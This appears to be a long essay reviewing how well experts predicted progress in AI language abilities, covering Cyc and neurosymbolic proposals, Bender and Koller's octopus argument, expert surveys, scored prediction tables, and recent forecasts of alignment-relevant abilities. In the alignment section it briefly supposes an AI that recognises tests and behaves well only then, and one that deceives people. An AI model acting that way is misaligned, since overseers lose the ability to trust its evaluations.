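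Some of the weaknesses he described remain. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the altered detail, or accepted a false premise. The question-answering networks of 2017 made similar mistakes far more often. People make them too; three of the four who tried a question about a made-up event answered with the name of a real treaty.

Written reasoning greatly improved the models' scores on some kinds of questions. When the researchers turned it down on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's 16-try score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision questions barely changed.

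### Whether explicit knowledge came back

Developers now often connect language models to the kinds of system that were expected to compete with them. In retrieval, for example, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) describes an early test in which relevant passages greatly improved answers to LAMA's questions.

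| Addition | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from Wikipedia (2020) | Questions typed into Google | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| Knowledge graph (2023) | Questions about an insurance database | 16% | 54% |
| Running code (2022) | School word problems with very large numbers | Under 25% | About 61% |

The retrieval system was much smaller than the model in the "without" column, so the table understates the benefit. The knowledge-graph result comes from data.world, a company that sells knowledge graphs. Its researchers had GPT-4 write queries, first for an ordinary database and then for a graph of the same data. In a follow-up, a program used the ontology to catch queries that made no sense and had the model repair them, which raised accuracy to 72%. NELL had used its ontology in a similar way to reject the claim that a city played hockey.

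A proof checker goes further, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. A model can make thousands of bad attempts without any being accepted. Kelly and colleagues write that models still miscount mugs but can now help with work such as computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Marcus sees all this as support for his side. In a July 2025 essay, "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI", he pointed out that a model which writes and runs a Python program is using symbol manipulation. One of his examples was Grok 4, which, on a test of expert-level questions, scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them.

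The usual reply is that these are tools that a learned model operates. The model reads the question, decides whether a program would help, writes it and interprets the result, so the tool never has to understand English. The tool can make the model's answers more accurate, but it is not the source of the model's language ability.

Tools make language models more reliable and extend what they can do, but they did not produce the models' language ability. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* had no tools and still handled language well. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without the kind of proof checker that DeepMind's silver-medal system had relied on a year earlier. Marcus could still argue that written reasoning is itself a kind of symbol manipulation,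 but if so, the models learned it without anyone having to build it in.

### What Lenat and Marcus proposed

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus complained that ChatGPT could state that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then claim there was no way to know whether he dies. They thought any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with a system like Cyc, and suggested five ways to do it.

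1. Cyc checks what the model writes and rejects false statements.
2. Cyc generates millions or billions of obvious truths for the model to train on, such as that people believe cats can breathe.
3. The model translates English into CycL, Cyc's logical language.
4. Cyc works out what follows from a conversation and passes its conclusions to the model.
5. Cyc explains answers step by step, with a source for each step.

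The third idea was the most promising, because Cyc had got stuck on turning English into logic. GPT-3's first attempts were poor. Asked to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced a formula that treated the date as the thing doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might still be able to repair it. Models have since become good at writing formal languages, including database queries and computer-checkable proofs. The hybrid now exists, but it reverses Lenat's original plan, which was to use hand-written knowledge to teach a machine to read.

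Checking also became common, but with search engines, code and proof checkers instead of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up to the proposal, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. The second idea proved unnecessary, at least for questions as simple as the one about cats. In a 2023 tribute to Lenat, Marcus wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Models in 2026 do much of this, though their representations are harder to inspect than Cyc's rules.

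### The octopus

In the 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU", the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because text contains only expressions. They defined meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

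Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the octopus story as a prediction about behaviour. This does not refute the story's argument about meaning, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while chatbots have read a great deal about bears.

Some critics reject the definition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which text can reveal, as when Mahoney's blind person learns that the sky is blue by being told. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner can work out the meanings in a simple formal language if it can find out which expressions are equal, provided that each expression always means the same thing. When meaning depends on context, as it does in English, the task can be impossible for any program. Their result supports Bender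 and Koller in part, but it concerns working out exact meaning in every case, which people do not manage either.

Another reply is that today's models don't learn only from text, since many also train on images. Bender and Koller accepted that a system trained only on the text of computer programs might learn something of what the programs mean if it could interpret tests showing which outputs go with which inputs. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks runs such tests millions of times, so by their standard it gives a model part of what they said text alone lacks, at least for code.

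The doubt persists in other forms, such as a University of Sydney writer's claim (2026) that for language models, language is the intelligence and "there's nothing underneath". That claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment on Dallas and Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude's features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line of verse ending in that word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that models keep a special set of internal representations available to reason with and describe in words. There is clearly something underneath, but these findings can't show that it connects to the world in the way Bender and Koller require.

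Accepting their argument would change some of the verdicts on earlier predictions.

| Prediction | Judged by use | If text alone cannot give meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program can pick the right "pen" | Failed | Held for models trained only on text, if picking it requires understanding |
| Lenat, 1995: hand-written axioms are the only way | Failed | Failed |
| Mahoney, 2006: learning to predict text will beat hand-coding | Held | Held, since he meant knowledge that a written test can check |
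| Hinton, 2015: machines with common sense by 2025 | Held in part | Open |
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning has little to offer on common sense | Failed | Open |

Bender and Koller's argument does not support Lenat's approach, because a CycL assertion about pens is also just a string of symbols that a program relates to other symbols. The people who wrote the assertion knew what a pen was, but so did the people who wrote the text that language models learn from. The same is true of Google's Knowledge Graph and NELL. If Bender and Koller are right, none of the three approaches produced understanding, though learning from text still produced the most capable systems.

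## Expert surveys and the overall score

People still quote Lenat, Hinton and Marcus because their predictions were bold. Researchers with less bold views had little reason to publish them, so quotations give a skewed picture of what the field expected. Surveys give a more balanced one because they include people who would never have written down a forecast. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

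### Which methods researchers backed

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people, 17 of them active AI researchers, at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human tasks. The technical approaches they could choose from included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base like Cyc's. In a magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported that no single technique had strong support from more than a few people. Probability theory did best, and most respondents wanted to combine several approaches. The summary gives no percentages, but each of the 21 respondents would count for almost five percentage points.

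One respondent pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Aristo's success on an eighth-grade science exam ten years later fits that description well. The group was more cautious about conversation. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for passing a Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance.

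Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in late 2012 and early 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked which approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick any number of the 17 options, and ticked 4.7 on average.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
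| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that is still completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Bayesian nets (a way of reasoning with probabilities) | 2.6% |

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets later made language models possible, but at most 35.5% of respondents can have ticked all three. Neural networks got nearly twice as many votes as logic, so the field already favored the approach that later succeeded. This required less foresight because a neural network had just won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

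The list had no option for hand-coded knowledge. Logic-based systems were the closest match, though Lenat's supporters might also have ticked integrated architectures. Probability theory had come first in 2009 and Bayesian nets came last here, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording and on who replies. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, and only 29 came from the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options.

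They also checked whether people who favoured a given method expected human-level AI sooner or later than others did, and found no relevant correlation.

### Forecasts for eight language tasks

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Each respondent saw a random selection from 32 tasks and estimated when AI would be able to do them. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, even if none chose to.

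The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%. Most of the dates on which AI first did each task come from Alexander's 2023 essay grading the survey, *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Key wording | Forecast | First met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up simple facts online | "better than an expert on the relevant topic" | 2023 | 2022 |
| Transcribe speech | "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" | 2024 | 2022 |
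| Translate | As well as someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | 2024 | Probably by 2024 |
| Staff a telephone bank | "without annoying customers more than humans" | 2024 | Unclear |
| Write a high-school history essay | "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 | 2023, disputed |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Better than an expert with internet access | 2026 | 2022 |
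| Answer questions with no definite answer | "Give good answers in natural language" | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a bestseller | "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | Not established |

For the five tasks with a date in the last column, the forecasts were one, two, three, four and four years too late, so the typical error was about three years. This makes the respondents look slightly more accurate than they were, because the error is not yet measurable for tasks that AI still cannot do.

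Alexander counted translation as unmet in 2023. The following year, Jianhao Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators, though more than senior ones. A junior professional should translate better than an untrained bilingual, so 2024 looks about right. This is uncertain, though, because the survey question covered most types of text in most popular languages, and Yan's team tested only a few of each.

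The essay is disputed because Levermore (2023), who graded the same survey that March, judged that AI had not yet managed it. The disagreement moves the date by months at most. The wording is a bigger problem, because it leaves unclear whether "plagiarism detectors" include programs that detect machine-written text.

It may never be clear whether AI has written a bestseller. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports on a study that found thousands of self-published Amazon books at least half written by AI, but putting a book on sale is much easier than getting it onto a bestseller list. An Arabic opinion piece published by Annabaa (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether the first AI-written novel has reached those lists. If a famous author used AI to write most of a novel, it might still sell because of the author's name.

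Alexander called the 2016 respondents' accuracy "mind-boggling", largely because they seemed to have picked exactly the right year for the essay, but that match depends on which answers are counted. Grace and her colleagues asked some people in which year machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do a task, and others how likely this was within a given number of years. The first group's median for the essay was 2023, and the two groups combined give 2026. Counting only the first group's answers lowers the average of the five errors from 2.8 years to 2.6, but it makes the forecast for simple facts a year too early and the one for transcription four years too late.

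Wording mattered even more for human-level AI. The survey's forecast was 45 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years until they could do every job better and more cheaply. The economist Robin Hanson instead asked researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human level in 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that most said less than a tenth of the way, which implies well over a century in total.

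Levermore gave the 2016 forecasts for all 32 tasks, including games and robotics, a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But by Levermore's count only ten of the 32 tasks (31%) had become feasible, and giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the respondents deserve credit for judging the overall pace. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). They deserve less credit for predicting which tasks would come first, because AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics.

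The follow-up survey in summer 2022 suggests that luck played a larger part in the 2016 results than it first seemed. The questions were the same, but about 94% of the respondents were new. ChatGPT came out three months later and, by Alexander's account, achieved five of the tasks for the first time. The respondents had expected those tasks to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. They also gave future dates for tasks that AI could already do, such as winning at poker.

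Alexander suspects that people give a stock answer of five to ten years for anything that sounds moderately hard, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Forecasts based only on knowledge of AI should have moved earlier after such fast progress. A stock answer of seven years happened to be about right in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022.

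### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Researchers can also misjudge one another's views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, run in May and June 2022, of people who worked on natural-language processing (NLP). Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many others would. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

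| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough for practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31% to 38% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

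The survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement was on the statement about scaling. The statement was very strong, since it covered every important problem and any computing power that might exist this century. A researcher could expect larger models to become excellent at conversation and still disagree with it. Even so, respondents thought nearly three times as many of their colleagues agreed with it as really did, probably because enthusiasts for scaling were vocal and most respondents used Twitter. Respondents who felt completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group.

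This makes it harder to reconstruct expert opinion from quotations. The panellist who brought up the rabbit in the headlights in 2015, for instance, was giving one person's impression of the mood, which could have been as far off as the guesses in 2022.

The survey overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the main professional association's members. They were about twice as likely as Europeans to say that text-only models could understand language. Half of respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary. It isn't clear that they were right, since the best models of 2026 handle language without it, but the word "some" makes the survey's statement almost impossible to refute.

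### Twenty predictions

The predictions in the next table were made or fell due between 2005 and 2018, have a known author, and are clear enough to score. "Rules" covers hand-written knowledge, symbols and built-in linguistic structure, including proposals to combine these with learning. "Facts" covers databases of linked facts, including those filled automatically from text. The table omits survey medians because a forecast of a 50% chance by some year can't be scored as right or wrong on its own.

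| Who and when | Claim | Backed | Kind | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 2001 | Cyc has 100 million assertions | Rules | Date | 2007 | Failed |
| Lenat, 2001 | Cyc has learned all that humanity knows | Rules | Date | 2011 | Failed |
| Norvig, 2006 | Open publishing alone won't build the Semantic Web | None | Barrier | None | Held |
| Mahoney, 2006 | Predicting text beats hand-coding | Learning | Route | None | Held |
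| Mahoney, 2006 | Far more text makes models worse | Learning | Barrier | None | Failed |
| Gartner, 2007 | 80% of public websites carry labels | Facts | Date | 2012 | Failed |
| Gartner, 2007 | Most web pages carry labels | Facts | Date | 2017 | Failed |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | Use unlabelled text and simple models | Learning | Route | None | Held in part |
| Pew's sceptics, 2010 | The Semantic Web falls short of its creators' hopes | None | Date | 2020 | Held |
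| Poon and colleagues, 2010 | Machine reading learns from raw text with Markov logic | Facts | Route | None | Held in part |
| Church, 2011 | Rules and theory return | Rules | Route and date | 2010s | Both failed |
| Todai Robot team, 2011 | A program passes the University of Tokyo's exam | None | Date | 2021 | Failed |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Word statistics won't solve Winograd schemas | Rules | Barrier | None | Failed |
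| Hinton, 2014 | Deep learning tells the story of a video | Learning | Route and date | 2019 | Route held, date held in part |
| Hinton, 2015 | Thought vectors bring common sense | Learning | Route and date | 2025 | Both held in part |
| Sutskever, 2015 | A really smart system will have attention | Learning | Route | None | Held |
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning has little to offer on common sense | Rules | Barrier | None | Failed |
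| Manning, 2018 | Built-in structure is the key to learning without labels | Rules | Route | None | Failed |
| LeCun, 2018 | Programs find structure themselves by predicting | Learning | Route | None | Held |
| Brooks, 2018 | An agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | None | Date | 2023 to 2027 | Held in part |

Three of the predictions contain both a route claim and a date claim, so there are 23 claims to count.

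| Kind of claim | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Route | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Barrier | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Forecasters did much worse on dates than on methods. In all six failures, they expected something that came later than predicted or has not happened at all. The only date claim that fully held was the Pew sceptics' view that the Semantic Web would disappoint by 2020. In the 2016 survey, by contrast, the forecasts for language tasks were too late. This may be because Lenat was promoting a project, while Grace's respondents answered confidentially and had no project to promote.

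The comparison is somewhat unfair to predictions about dates, though, because a prediction about the method has unlimited time to come true if it sets no deadline. If language models had arrived in 2040 instead of around 2020, Mahoney would look just as right about the method.

Being right about the method did not clearly help anyone predict the date. Mahoney, Sutskever and LeCun named methods that worked but gave no dates. Hinton gave both a method and a date, and each time he was at least partly right about the method and partly right about the date. Church was wrong about both. Hinton is therefore the only successful forecaster to generalise from, and Müller and Bostrom's larger sample showed no link between the methods people favoured and the dates they gave.

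### Marking the table more harshly

The verdicts above involve judgement calls, so the table below shows how much the result depends on them. Each cell gives the number of claims that held, held in part and failed, in that order.

| How the claims are marked | Rules | Facts | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0, 0, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 1 |
| With a stricter meaning of "understanding" | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
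| Without the five most famous forecasters | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Counting vague predictions as failures | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 1, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |

The other four claims backed no method. Two of them held, one held in part and one failed.

Many researchers would want a stricter meaning of "understanding". In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues found that only 29% of 303 researchers saw the language systems of the time as intelligent. A stricter meaning, like Bender and Koller's argument, leaves Hinton's 2015 forecast and Marcus's claim about common sense open, which removes three claims from the count. The verdicts on the other claims don't change. Levesque, for example, predicted the result of a test. LeCun's claim was about structure, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites experiments on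 models' internal workings as evidence that they represent the hierarchical structure of sentences.

Leaving out the famous forecasters (Lenat, Hinton, Marcus, Sutskever and LeCun) has a larger effect, shrinking learning's advantage to one claim that held and one that held in part, both about using ordinary text. Hinton, Sutskever and LeCun are so famous largely because neural networks worked. People who were just as confident in other kinds of learning programs are harder to find today, and their failed predictions would count against learning if anyone collected them.

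Nine further predictions were too vague to test: two of Lenat's, Marcus's remark that deep learning might be approaching a wall, Gartner's forecast about ontologies, Cardoso's "five to ten years", Google's "critical first step", Sutskever's guarantee, Hinton's translating earpiece and IBM's promise to help doctors. Counting all nine as failures lowers the share of claims that fully held from 26% to 19%. The share falls for every route, but learning still has the highest.

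The biggest weakness remains that the claims are not independent. Church, Levesque, Marcus and Manning were all wrong, and Mahoney and LeCun were right, because neural networks trained on large amounts of text succeeded. Those verdicts are closer to a single surprising event than to the results of separate experiments. The failures of Cyc's growth targets and of Gartner's forecasts are separate evidence, but they mostly show that projects which depend on a lot of human labour grow more slowly than their supporters expect.

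### Earlier studies of AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert ones. A set of 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to forecasts of this kind.

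The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because most of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future and nobody could measure their accuracy. Two groups can also give similar answers even when only one has good reasons for them. But the experts disagreed with one another by 50 years or more, so most of them had to be wrong by a lot.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation fits the record on language well. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and a forecaster with a 20-year horizon may never find out. They also distinguish progress that only takes work, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Lenat treated common sense as a matter of work, to be finished once his staff had entered enough assertions. He never showed that no new idea was necessary, which Armstrong and Sotala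 would require before accepting such a forecast.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of famous predictions and found that people often exaggerate them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, is notorious for writing in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough terrain or dealing with others face to face. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Some forecasts in the table of 20 may also have been misreported, because Lenat's from 2001 and Hinton's from 2015 reached the public through journalists.

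Muehlhauser also looked at who had made the 65 predictions in one collection. About 70% came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection moved in some of the same circles, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more machine-learning researchers. Most early AI papers didn't discuss how fast the field would move, possibly because doubters had less reason to bring it up.

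Hindsight is harder to correct for. Muehlhauser was impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, but admitted that nobody who knows what happened next can tell how convincing it would have seemed at the time. Mahoney's 2006 essay raises the same difficulty. It reads like a description of GPT now, but a sensible reader in 2006 could have passed over it as one web page among many, written by someone who worked on file compression.

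On a separate page about timelines, Muehlhauser argued that it is probably easier to predict what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because money and other incentives favour abilities over particular methods. The surveys support this. In 2012 and 2013, fewer than 40% of respondents ticked neural networks, even though they could choose as many methods as they liked. Three years later, respondents to a similar survey predicted the dates of several language abilities to within about three years. The 20 predictions seem to show the opposite, since those about methods did better, but the surveys are the fairer comparison because nobody picked the respondents for having been right.

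Short-range forecasts with stated probabilities have not done much better. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for his AI predictions for that year. He did best where he could extend a measured trend, and worst where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a research area was "hot". *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* found that combined AI forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users build up a public track record, clearly beat simple baselines. Alexander reports that their advantage was smaller on AI than on other subjects, though that could be because the site's AI questions were harder.

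## What the record means for forecasts of abilities that matter for alignment

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Some abilities make alignment more important or change how hard it is. An AI that could do AI research by itself might speed up progress on everything else, leaving people less time to fix mistakes. One that could help with biological or cyber attacks would let a small group do far more damage. A system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only during tests. A system that understands human intentions would cause fewer accidents, but it would also be better at deceiving people if it had a reason to.

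Governments and AI companies plan partly around forecasts of when abilities that matter for alignment will arrive. The experts of 2005 to 2018 predicted dates poorly, and those who doubted that machines could learn language from text also predicted poorly which methods would work. Enough forecasts made since 2022 have reached their target dates to check whether experts still make the same mistakes.

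### Tests that AI passed early

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose answers were known by 2025. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

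| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, nearly the worst possible. The experts did better, but they also gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance.

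These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But over the 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a program that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though there was still no evidence that it did better than extending the trend.

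The institute found a similar error in biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

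In the most recent scoring, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some that Todd had made for a panel run by the same institute. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel gave lower figures, but models had reached 40% a year before the deadline and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and it could do so by April.

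Todd blames part of the error on people misinterpreting models' scores. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast 12% two years later. If the score instead doubles every six months, it will reach 64%. Growth has to level off before 100%, but early doublings look small because they add only a few points.

The largest miss was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's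 July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. What they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd has argued publicly since early 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, and so has a reason to favor this conclusion. But the list includes Todd's own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

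### Help that people did not get

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people with their work. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and let them use AI tools on randomly selected tasks. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers themselves believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

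METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that this time AI cut how long tasks took by 18% for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. The true saving is probably larger, because the people who gained most from AI tended to avoid the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part.

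The experts were wrong about early 2025, but their forecast may have been premature by only a year or two. Nobody can say by how much, because measuring the tools' effect requires some programmers to work without them, and fewer will agree to as the tools improve.

A trial in biology produced a similar surprise. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with predictions from 77 forecasters.

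| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the bottom row are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77, too few to tell whether models helped slightly or hindered. The trial is still strong evidence against the median forecast, which implied about 21 successes in the group with models. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, possibly because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists in the sample, their larger error could also be due to chance.

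These results suggest that forecasters have underestimated how soon models would do well on tests and overestimated how much that would help people. For example, a novice with excellent advice can still contaminate the cells in an experiment. The pattern has exceptions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July, so customers evidently found the models useful sooner than expected. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

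None of these scored forecasts was about cyberattacks or awareness of being tested, and the programming trials are only indirect evidence on AI research, so applying the record to those abilities means extrapolating.

### Superhuman researchers in 2027

The boldest current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before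 2028.

The main evidence for the forecast is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, if the 80% is a share of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale). The figure is very uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the same calculation then gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4. AI would be a useful assistant at 1.2, while the forecast might be too cautious at 2.4.

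The group has also revised its forecasts often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed Kokotajlo, and he now thought AI would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. It also acknowledged that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any would.

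The November forecast came less than three months later. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Frequent revision is a good habit, much better than Lenat's practice of keeping the plan and moving the deadline. But a model that gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens may be badly wrong, and the group still uses it. Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs that match METR's estimate, and get a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Those runs were very unlikely under the August model, so their other assumptions may be unusual too.

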